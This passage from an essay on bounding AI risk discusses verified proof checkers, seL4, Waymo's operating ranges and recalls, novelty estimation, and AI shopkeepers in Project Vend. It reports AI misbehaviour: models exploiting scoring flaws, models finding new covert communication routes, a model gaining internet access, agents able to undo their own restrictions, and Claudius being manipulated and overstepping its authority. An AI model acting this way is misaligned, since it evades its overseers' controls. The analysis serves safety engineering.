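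Lean now also comes with checkers that have themselves been verified. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof assumes set theory is consistent, and that the compiler could still introduce an error. Lean's developers therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same method. A fault in one compiler is unlikely to appear in the other. According to 新智元, the original version of con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to accept the Riemann proof.

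Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked. This is only partly reassuring, because models have exploited flaws in other scoring programs. The restriction to one bit is a second defence, because an AI that fools the checker can make people believe a false theorem but can't also send them a plan.

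### An operating system with a proof

Software engineers use the same kind of proof for programs that do more than check mathematics. An operating system also has a kernel, the central program that decides which other programs may use each part of the memory and each device. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that one such kernel, with roughly 8,700 lines of C, never does anything its mathematical specification doesn't allow.

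The specification states what the kernel may do in response to each request a program can make. The proof covers every request in every state the kernel can reach. Later proofs showed that, under the specification, a program can't use the kernel to change memory it doesn't have permission to change. For some processors, researchers also proved that the machine code matches the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

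The seL4 proof bounds what programs can do in a domain that nobody could search. It doesn't depend on a list of attacks, and it applies to a superintelligent program as much as to a clumsy one. It doesn't show that the programs running on seL4 are harmless. If the owner gives an agent permission to send email, the kernel will let the agent send any email.

The seL4 project says its proof assumes that the hardware behaves as specified, is not tampered with, and runs within its permitted operating conditions. The proof also assumes that devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either trustworthy or restricted by other hardware. The project warns that its proof of confidentiality doesn't cover some channels through which information could leak, such as the time an operation takes.

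The assumption about hardware sometimes fails on ordinary computers. Kim, Daly and colleagues found in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change bits in neighbouring rows. They caused such errors in 110 of the 129 modules they tested. A program on a vulnerable machine might alter memory it has no permission to access, just by reading its own. The theorem about seL4 would still be true but would not apply to that machine. Thompson's tone discriminator similarly relied on physical effects that were missing from its logical diagram.

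The proof is still useful despite these exceptions, because it lets a reviewer concentrate on a short list of assumptions instead of considering anything a hostile program might try. The reviewer can then, for example, buy memory that resists this fault. A threat model for the machine is much easier to complete when most possible routes pass through a component with a proven bound.

The labour needed to verify software used to be a serious obstacle. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, for a program that one person could read in a few days. AI is now reducing that labour. The security firm Zellic combined AI models with human experts to prove how a complete Linux process behaves when it runs a particular program (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). The proof covers the machine code directly, so it doesn't rely on a compiler, though it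 still relies on a model of the processor.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from software to its effects on the world. A safety guarantee would have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is out of reach, the guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

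Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a 1,000-litre water tank. The pump delivers at most 10 litres a minute, and a separate valve starts to close when the tank holds 950 litres and takes two minutes to shut. At most 20 more litres can enter, so the tank never holds more than 970 litres and can't overflow. We can prove this without knowing anything about the AI's intelligence or goals. But the proof depends on a world model in which water enters only through the valve. If the tank is open and it rains, or if the AI persuades a technician to fit a bypass pipe, the tank may overflow.

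Andrew Dickson makes the main criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, and nobody has an accurate enough description of the threats that worry people most. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, we would need a detailed and reliable model of human biology and measurements of the people exposed to it. In terms of the rich-domain definition, the known mechanics don't let us easily rule out the harm, and a verifier can't supply the missing mechanics.

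Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, answered such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that supporters of the programme don't need a perfect model of the whole world for every use, and can start with limited applications and models that allow for ignorance. A cautious model can give a guarantee without an exact forecast. In the tank example, engineers who are unsure about the rain could assume that up to 20 litres enter each minute from all sources. If the valve shuts out all of those sources, the tank still never holds more than 990 litres. If up to 30 litres could enter each minute, the tank might hold 1,010, and the engineers would have to shut the valve sooner.

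This reply works well for rain, because the engineers know that rain can fall into an open tank and can estimate how much. It works less well for the technician with the bypass pipe. The engineers can allow for uncertainty about a quantity they have included, but a wider range for rainfall won't cover water that enters another way. They could add a general allowance for unknown inflows, but they would need some reason to think it was large enough. They may have such a reason if the tank is locked and no technician is nearby.

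The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a related programme called Safeguarded AI. Since the 2024 paper, AI has made verification much easier, as con-leche and the Riemann proof show. World models are harder to improve this way, because a proof checker can't detect omissions from a model. If an AI talks to people, its world model has to bound what a conversation could lead them to do. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that even the best human persuaders are a poor guide to that bound.

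## Field records of systems with a declared operating range

Engineers can model a water tank well enough to prove that it won't overflow, but nobody can do this for a city street. The makers of driverless cars instead narrow the domain by declaring the conditions in which a car may drive itself. These conditions are the car's *operating range*, which engineers call the operational design domain. Records from the road then show how often something goes wrong within that range.

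### Conditions and events

California's regulations define an operating range by geographic area, type of road, speed, weather, time of day and any other limits on where a system is "designed to properly operate". Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the range that the state has approved for the company's robotaxis. The range covers large mapped areas of Northern and Southern California, including every kind of road from freeways to driveways, every speed limit, every hour of the day, and all rain and fog. It excludes roads with widespread snow or ice. Waymo designs its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" if they meet conditions outside the range, for example by pulling over somewhere safe.

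The declared operating range lists the conditions a car may drive in, not the events it may encounter there. It excludes icy roads, but a car on an approved street on a dry afternoon may still meet a loose horse or a carnival float. Declaring a range therefore rules out some causes of crashes without listing the rest.

The international standard ISO 21448 deals with what remains. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as when a car's camera works perfectly but its software mistakes a white lorry for the sky. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, the 2022 edition, sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

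| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: engineers know that the car copes | Area 2: engineers know that the car doesn't cope |
| Unknown | Area 4: the car would cope, but nobody has checked | Area 3: the car wouldn't cope, and nobody knows |

Suppose a car would misjudge the width of a cyclist carrying a ladder sideways. The scenario belongs in Area 3 until somebody thinks of it or a car meets such a cyclist, and then it moves to Area 2. Engineers can move it to Area 1 by improving the software. They can also exclude it from the operating range, though they would then have to keep the car away from cyclists.

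The standard requires engineers to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet other unsafe ones, according to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* from ASAM, an organisation that sets standards for vehicle testing. They don't have to eliminate Area 3 entirely. A threat model that met this standard could be incomplete, as long as the threats it missed were rare.

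That aim is sensible if events on the road happen by chance, but not if somebody is trying to cause them. The standard's 2019 predecessor covered reasonably foreseeable misuse but, according to the standards catalogue Genorma, excluded deliberate alteration of the system, termed "feature abuse".

### What the crash record covers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

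| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common than for human drivers, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less common, probably because a robotaxi can do little about the driver behind it. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require the company to file, and anyone can download the data.

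Crash counts have an advantage over a list of scenarios because they include any crashes whose causes nobody foresaw.

But the totals leave out other kinds of harm. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that when a robotaxi stops because it can't proceed safely, it may get in the way of an emergency crew. Existing safety terms mainly covered losses such as crashes, and this case involves no crash. California has since adopted rules for such cases. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the cars have two minutes to comply.

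The comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, and the five areas get little snow. Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. The company makes that judgement before it releases a new software version, using a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence that no unreasonable risk remains.

Even 271 million miles provides little evidence about very rare events. *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a study that calculated that driverless cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles to provide clear statistical evidence about deaths and injuries. A simple rule gives a similar answer. If an event has never happened in n miles, we can be 95% confident that it happens less often than once every n/3 miles, because an event expected three times in that distance would have only a 5% chance (e^−3) of never happening. For Waymo, n/3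 is about 90 million miles. If Waymo's software drove all of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that American vehicles cover each year, an event that its cars have never met could happen about 35,000 times a year without contradicting the record so far.

### Situations that Waymo's plans did not cover

Waymo has recalled its cars several times since late 2025 because they handled certain situations badly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, and this had not caused the problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other vehicles will do. The new software sometimes calculated that a car waiting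 for a school bus was blocking the bus, so the car moved off. Waymo received 12 citations for this, but no car hit anyone.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. Floods must have been on Waymo's list of hazards, since the software could detect one, but it lacked a safe response to a flood on a fast road. Waymo narrowed the operating range the same day, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to avoid fast roads when and where flooding was likely.

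Waymo's cars had more difficulty with roadworks. On six occasions in April 2026, they drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June.

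The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, all without injuries or collisions. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, on 6 November another car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a spokesperson who called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in every city. It also recalled all 4,488 of its cars a second time because they didn't always stay stopped when police signalled by hand. It had no remedy for this by the end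 of November.

Anyone listing what a driver might meet would soon think of roadworks, floods and school buses. But each of these categories covers many cases, and the software handled only some of them. A threat model can therefore include the right categories and still miss the route that matters.

Narrowing the range was a cruder remedy than updating the software, but more dependable. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, however the cones are arranged. Avoiding freeways removes the unlisted cases there as well as the listed ones. But it also removes a useful service, and the cars still drive on ordinary streets, which have roadworks too.

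### Many rare events

Developers of autonomous vehicles who test by driving, recording failures and fixing them may never stop finding new ones. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this approach can fail if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that a great many types of surprise are each very rare but together common.

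Here are two invented roads on which a car meets the same number of dangerous surprises at first. The engineers fix each type of surprise perfectly after seeing it once.

| | Road with a few common types | Road with many rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each type occurs once every | 1 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Surprises at the start | one every 100,000 miles | one every 100,000 miles |
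| Types fixed after 10 million miles | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
| Surprises after those fixes | almost none | one every 100,100 miles |

On the second road, the engineers have fixed 100 dangerous faults, but the car is hardly any safer. To halve the rate of surprises, they would have to drive about 6.9 billion miles, 25 times Waymo's driverless total. A bigger fleet would cover the distance sooner but would also meet more surprises each day. *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* (Squair, 2018) makes this point with reference to Koopman, noting that very rare events become visible when a company puts ten times as many cars on the road.

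The example is pessimistic because it assumes that each fix covers only one type. Koopman expects it to help if engineers use what they have seen to imagine whole classes of unusual situations. An engineer who has seen a cyclist carrying a ladder, for instance, can also prepare for one carrying a surfboard. The example also assumes that every fix works, which is optimistic because Waymo's first update for roadworks did not.

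Waymo's low crash rates show that surprises bad enough to injure people have been rare so far on city streets. To tell which of the two roads those streets resemble, we would also need to know whether the remaining surprises are a few recurring types or a different type each time.

Koopman has some hope for remote assistance, in which people help the cars from a distance. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls it "the unlikely hero", though he wants the industry to get serious about how well it works. Like the mentor in Plaut and colleagues' theorems, a remote assistant can deal with a situation that nobody listed. But the car has to detect when it needs help, and the cars in Phoenix drove past the closure signs.

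### Estimating the chance of something new

A company can estimate from its own log how likely the next event is to be of a new type. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of events seen)

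Suppose a company has logged 10,000 unusual events and sorted them into types, and 120 types have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next event is of a new type is 120/10,000, or 1.2%, so the company should expect about 12 of the next 1,000 events to be of new types.

An event removed at random from the log has a 1.2% chance of being the only one of its type, in which case it would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 9,999. If all the events come from the same source and their order doesn't matter, the next event should be new about as often, which is why this method works. The formula that Schipper studied also gives the chance of a new kind of event, but it depends on how much novelty a person expects, while Good-Turing uses only the log.

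The 1.2% is the combined chance of all the missing types, and we can't infer from it how many there are or how many of them would be harmful. It could come from a single type, though one that common would almost certainly have turned up already, or from 12,000 types that each make up one event in a million, which would put the company on Koopman's second road.

The estimate also depends on how people classify the events. Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. If an analyst counts all 13 events as one type, no type has occurred exactly once and the estimate is zero. Another analyst might count each event as a separate type, because the traffic and the position of the cones were different every time, which makes the estimate 13/13, or 100%. A sensible classification groups two events together if the same fix would prevent both, but people often don't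 know whether it would until they have tried it.

Those 13 events also weren't independent. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, and all seven in the Bay Area happened on another. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so we may learn little more from 13 events than from three or four.

Good-Turing also requires the source of events to stay the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update, and every change in the cars' surroundings, may invalidate earlier experience. In the school bus recall, for example, the first known case of a car driving on because of the fault came on 22 September 2025, a few weeks after Waymo began to release the new software. A log that ended in July could not have contained the fault, however many miles it covered, because the software that caused it was not yet on the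 road.

### A short list of acne treatments

An operating range can also include a list of permitted actions. For example, a state might let a medical AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only for a short list of topical treatments.

Physicians supervise the AI less closely as it treats more patients:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | approves every prescription before it takes effect |
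| Up to the 500th | reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | checks a sample each week |

The list of treatments limits what the AI can prescribe, as long as the system enforces it. For example, the list excludes isotretinoin capsules, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects. We can therefore know without any records of past patients that the AI can't prescribe them, no matter what a patient types or how badly the AI reasons.

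Nobody has a list of the patients who might apply, what they will say, or what other conditions they have. A patient may have a different skin disease that looks like acne, or forget to mention an allergy. Some topical acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy, and a patient may not yet know that she is pregnant. In such cases, the AI may choose a permitted treatment that is wrong for the patient. Its options are narrow even though the circumstances are rich. The short list of treatments limits how much harm a mistake is likely to do, but the AI can still make mistakes in many ways.

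The reviews can help with those mistakes, within limits we can calculate. If physicians find no problem of a given kind in the first 100 patients, then by the same rule as for the cars, it could still affect up to 3% of patients. After 500 patients, the figure is 0.6%. Once the weekly sampling starts, the chance of finding a mistake depends on the sample size. If physicians checked one prescription in ten, a mistake that affected one patient in 1,000 would turn up in the sample about once every 10,000 patients. Physicians also have to be able to recognize the mistake, which is difficult if the patient left out the important fact.

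Only the approval stage can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it, though the later reviews can prevent a repeat. Relying on those reviews may be good enough when the harm is a mild skin reaction, but it would be a poor arrangement for a drug whose first dose could kill someone.

A longer list would give less reassurance. If the state also let an AI renew 200 common medications for chronic conditions, those drugs would form 19,900 pairs. Many people with chronic conditions take several drugs at once, so the system would have to get many more combinations right than there are drugs on its list. However, renewing a drug that a patient already takes is usually safer than choosing a new one.

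### When an agent picks the event

Suppose that 10,000 visitors have entered a building through its four doors, all of which are busy. No way in has been used exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next entry uses a new one is zero. That night, a burglar comes in through the skylight. The estimate was a good one for visitors, who use whichever door is convenient, but it didn't apply to the burglar, who picked the skylight because nobody was watching it.

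An agent that chooses its actions can also affect what the log contains. If it does only familiar things for its first 10,000 actions, the log will contain nothing unusual, and the agent can still do something new when it has most to gain. This can happen even if the agent isn't hiding anything, because it may not have had a reason to look for another route until then.

Rarity doesn't protect people against such an agent either. An arrangement of cones that would send a driverless car into oncoming traffic might arise by chance only once in a billion miles. It probably wouldn't have occurred in Waymo's 271 million miles, and engineers could reasonably treat it as a tiny risk. But anyone who discovered the arrangement could set it up with a dozen cones. ISO 21448's test for unknown scenarios is whether a car is sufficiently unlikely to meet them, which has no clear meaning when someone else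 decides how often it does.

When engineers fix a fault that arises by chance, other faults don't become more common, but an agent that has lost one route may look for another. When OpenAI fixed the flaws its models had been using to communicate, the models looked for another route within days.

When events happen by chance, a field record can support a limit on how often unlisted routes lead to the harms people have counted, provided the system and its surroundings stay much the same. The record can't show that a threat model is complete, but a low enough limit may make completeness unnecessary. More miles or patients don't provide such a limit if an agent is searching for unlisted routes, because it needs only one and can use it as soon as it finds it.

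A restriction on the operating range can restrain a scheming AI as well as a careless one, but only if the AI can't remove it. A list of permitted drugs restrains both if separate software rejects every other drug. Waymo changes its cars' maps as one way to keep them off roads that are likely to flood, but a capable agent with access to a car's software might change the maps back.

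## Where current AI deployments fall between narrow and rich

Companies use AI for many jobs besides driving and prescribing, often without declaring an operating range. Four questions help to place such a deployment between narrow and rich:

1. Can people list the system's outputs and consider each one?
2. Do known mechanics limit what the outputs can lead to?
3. Do people or other adaptive agents act on the outputs?
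4. Can the system run code, reach a network, keep memory or gain tools?

A reviewer should apply these questions to one harm at a time. If known mechanics rule out that harm, the deployment is narrow with respect to it, however many outputs the system has. If they don't, the deployment may still be narrow if the list of outputs is short and people can foresee where each output leads. Foreseeing this is harder when people act on the outputs or the system has tools, because either can add steps that aren't on the list.

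An email filter that labels each incoming message "inbox" or "spam" can't send the owner's password to a stranger, because it only chooses between two folders. It could make the owner miss a hospital appointment by hiding the email about it, and a reviewer can see this risk from the two labels alone. But the reviewer can't list the messages that will arrive, because spammers keep changing their wording until something gets through.

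Here are rough placings for eight common settings:

| Setting | Outputs listed? | Effects bounded? | Do people or agents act on the outputs? | Code, network, memory or tools? | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with fixed labels | yes | usually | sometimes | no | narrow |
| Prescriber with a fixed drug list | yes | partly | yes | no | narrow for the choice of drug, rich for the patients |
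| Proof generator behind a checker | yes, if only the verdict comes out | yes, for accepting false theorems | yes | only behind the checker | narrow, but much less so if people read the proof |
| Text chatbot | no | no | yes | often memory | rich |
| Coding agent in an isolated environment | no | while the isolation holds | yes, once somebody uses the code | runs code | uncertain |
| Browsing agent | no | no | yes | network | rich |
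| Team of agents | no | no | yes, including each other | usually several | rich |
| Robot in a public place | no | partly | yes | varies | narrow for some injuries, rich otherwise |

### Reasons and doubts

Where a classifier falls between narrow and rich depends on what happens after it assigns a label. If the label moves an email, that is one fixed step. If it leads a bank employee to investigate a customer, the employee could do many different things next. Repeated use also adds possibilities, since a classifier that marks 20 job applications "interview" or "reject" can produce about a million different shortlists. Nobody would read them all, but a reviewer can be sure that none includes a person who didn't apply.

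The prescriber and the proof generator are narrow for reasons already given, but only if the AI can't change the software that enforces the limit.

A coding agent is the hardest of the eight to place. Suppose it works for six hours on a copy of a company's program, with no network connection. As long as the isolation holds, it can ruin only the copy. Then an engineer moves the agent's code into the live product, where it runs with whatever access the product has. The company is relying on the engineer's review, and a hurried engineer may not read every line. The isolation may also fail. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

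A browsing agent can use any form on any website it can reach, so it gains new options whenever somebody publishes a page. It also reads text from strangers, who may write instructions for it to find. But a domain can be narrow even when the agent has a network connection. An agent that can only choose one of 200 cities on a weather site has 200 options, and somebody could check them all in an afternoon.

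A team of AI systems can be narrow if its members can exchange only fixed messages. For example, five classifiers with three labels each can produce only 243 combinations of labels. A team of agents that write freely to each other is not narrow in this way, because each reply changes what the others do next.

Physics limits some of what a robot can do. *Robot on aisle 7* (Schlosser, 2026) describes Tally, a robot that roams a Seattle grocery store and scans the shelves with cameras. Suppose a robot like this weighs 50 kilograms and can't move faster than one metre per second. Its energy of motion is at most 25 joules, about the same as a 2.5-kilogram bag of flour that has fallen one metre. That limits how badly it can hurt someone by driving into them, whatever its software does. But limiting its speed doesn't limit the energy it releases if it topples over. If its centre of mass is 60 centimetres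 up, that is about 290 joules, nearly 12 times as much.

A speed limit also doesn't stop a robot from blocking a fire exit or recording people who don't want to be filmed. Some of the customers Schlosser describes worried about their privacy, and others about jobs.

### A chatbot's effects through its users

A system that produces only text can still cause physical harm if somebody acts on what it writes. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. The suits also allege that ChatGPT coached people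 to kill themselves (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If so, its text could keep away the people most likely to step in before harm occurs.

OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders. It said no system can be perfect, but that it would keep working with experts on safeguards and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. In August 2026, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The Associated Press notes that the allegations may all concern events before then. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current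 version is less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the teenage version's protections don't work as intended.

The suits seek penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT operates, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They follow a June suit in which the Florida Attorney General alleged that ChatGPT facilitates and encourages self-harm and violence. Proving such a claim would involve showing what ChatGPT contributed in particular cases, which may be difficult when a user was already ill or angry.

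Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues have already shown that text from an AI can change what people believe and how much money they give away, so where a chatbot falls between narrow and rich doesn't depend on who wins the lawsuits. Those suits describe a slower form of this influence, in which the user comes to trust the chatbot over many conversations and then does something dangerous.

The states also argue that the harms were foreseeable. If they are right, the company could have included these routes to harm in its threat model, and it failed to protect people from them. A rich domain can still contain obvious dangers. The suits therefore support the claim that text can lead to harm more strongly than the claim that nobody could list the ways it might.

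The harder gaps arise because a reply's effect depends on who reads it. "Rest today and see how you feel tomorrow" is reasonable advice for someone with a cold but could be fatal for someone having a heart attack. A reviewer who saw only the reply couldn't tell which person it was for, and the user may not have mentioned the chest pain. Even a chatbot that could only choose from 200 approved replies would have this problem, although it couldn't help anyone plan an attack in detail.

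Parental controls and break reminders may make harmful conversations less common, but they don't bound what a conversation can lead to. A harm that affects one in a million users would still affect 100 people in every 100 million.

### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of an experiment in spring 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic told the model, nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

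Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It also had an email tool, which couldn't send real emails and instead passed messages to Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company whose staff restocked the refrigerator. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, but Claudius wasn't told this.

The shop lost money. One employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time, it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft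 drink that cost $15 online.

Claudius refused when employees asked for sensitive items or for instructions for making harmful substances. It did well against the kind of threat that AI developers usually list, but badly at ordinary shopkeeping.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic still doesn't know what caused the episode.

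Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which brought newer models and more tools:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Web access | search | better search and a browser |
| Records | its own notes | customer database, and stock records that showed what each item had cost |
| Collecting money | self-checkout and Venmo | also payment links that it could create |
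| Spending money | no payment interface | no payment interface, so a human had to approve purchases |
| Other AI agents | none | a chief executive and a merchandise maker |
| Locations | San Francisco | San Francisco, New York and London |

Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. Anthropic counts required procedures among the most useful changes. Claudius now had to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them, so it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic.

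The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Seymour agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and so shared many weaknesses. They also sometimes talked all night about "eternal transcendence". The merchandise agent did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate role.

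Employees kept finding new ways to get Claudius into trouble. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had won. Claudius then announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

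Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop. They manipulated Claudius into giving away all its stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Claudius's tools looked limited, but dealing with its customers involved onion law, wage law and office politics. Its options depended on what people could persuade it to do with a message or a price, which a list of its tools doesn't show.

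We can't tell from the project how often this would happen in an ordinary shop, because many of the customers were trying to make the model misbehave and there was no human shopkeeper for comparison. The project is good evidence that a small business is a rich domain. But in most of these stories the customers were more inventive than the AI, so it is weak evidence about what an agent more capable than its customers would do.

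### Changes behind the same name

Claudius kept its name, but its model, tools and colleagues changed, so anyone who had judged in spring 2025 how narrow or rich its domain was would have needed to judge it again by the end of the year.

Adding a tool changes the domain, because the agent can combine the new tool with the old ones. An agent with three tools can use them in 363 different sequences of up to five steps. A fourth tool raises this to 1,364, not counting the different inputs the agent could give each tool. Most of these sequences will be pointless, but some will do things no single tool can. For example, an assistant that can only read its owner's email can't buy anything. If it can also open web pages, it can ask a shop's website to reset the owner's password, find the reset link in the mailbox, and place an order with the saved card.

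A better model doesn't make the domain richer, because the same actions are open to it as before. But people often leave a route off a threat model because the current system is too clumsy to follow it, and the next one may not be. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) shows how soon a text model can become useful for a physical task. It describes an earlier experiment, from August 2025, in which two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to get a four-legged robot to perform various tasks. The team with access to Claude Opus 4.1 got more done, and faster. Someone classifying that model as a text chatbot might not have thought of robots, because the people supplied the link between the model and the robot.

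Letting a model work for longer can also expose new problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used what it had learned to build new tests. It explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. An agent that keeps working into a second day may try strange options that it would not have reached if it had given up after ten minutes.

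OpenAI writes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it is still building towards rigorous safety cases, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. That is a good reason to recheck where a deployment falls between narrow and rich each time the model changes.

Users may not notice such changes, because the product looks the same. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Faces 7 Lawsuits Claiming ChatGPT Drove People to Suicide, Delusions* (2025) reports that seven private lawsuits in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Users knew the product as ChatGPT both before and after that release. A change can also make a product safer, as OpenAI says of its version for teenagers.

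AI shopkeepers have also gained authority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how the project led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full control over running a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). In San Francisco, an AI manager called Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten its own policy and somebody had to remind it. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had described how a similar agent, Claudius, offered someone a job without having the authority to do so.

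### Can permissions make an agent narrow enough?

Many agents do routine work with a few fixed tools, and their owners may not need to list everything the agents could try. Employers similarly limit what a cashier can take from the till without a manager's key, rather than listing everything the cashier might do.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle returns. It can look up an order, refund up to $50, or pass the customer to a member of staff. Separate software rejects larger refunds and second refunds on the same order, and caps total refunds at $2,000 a day. Even if a customer finds an argument that nobody has thought of, or the agent itself is hostile and brilliant, the shop can't lose more than $2,000 a day in refunds. If the owner checks the accounts every Monday, the shop can lose at most $14,000 between checks.

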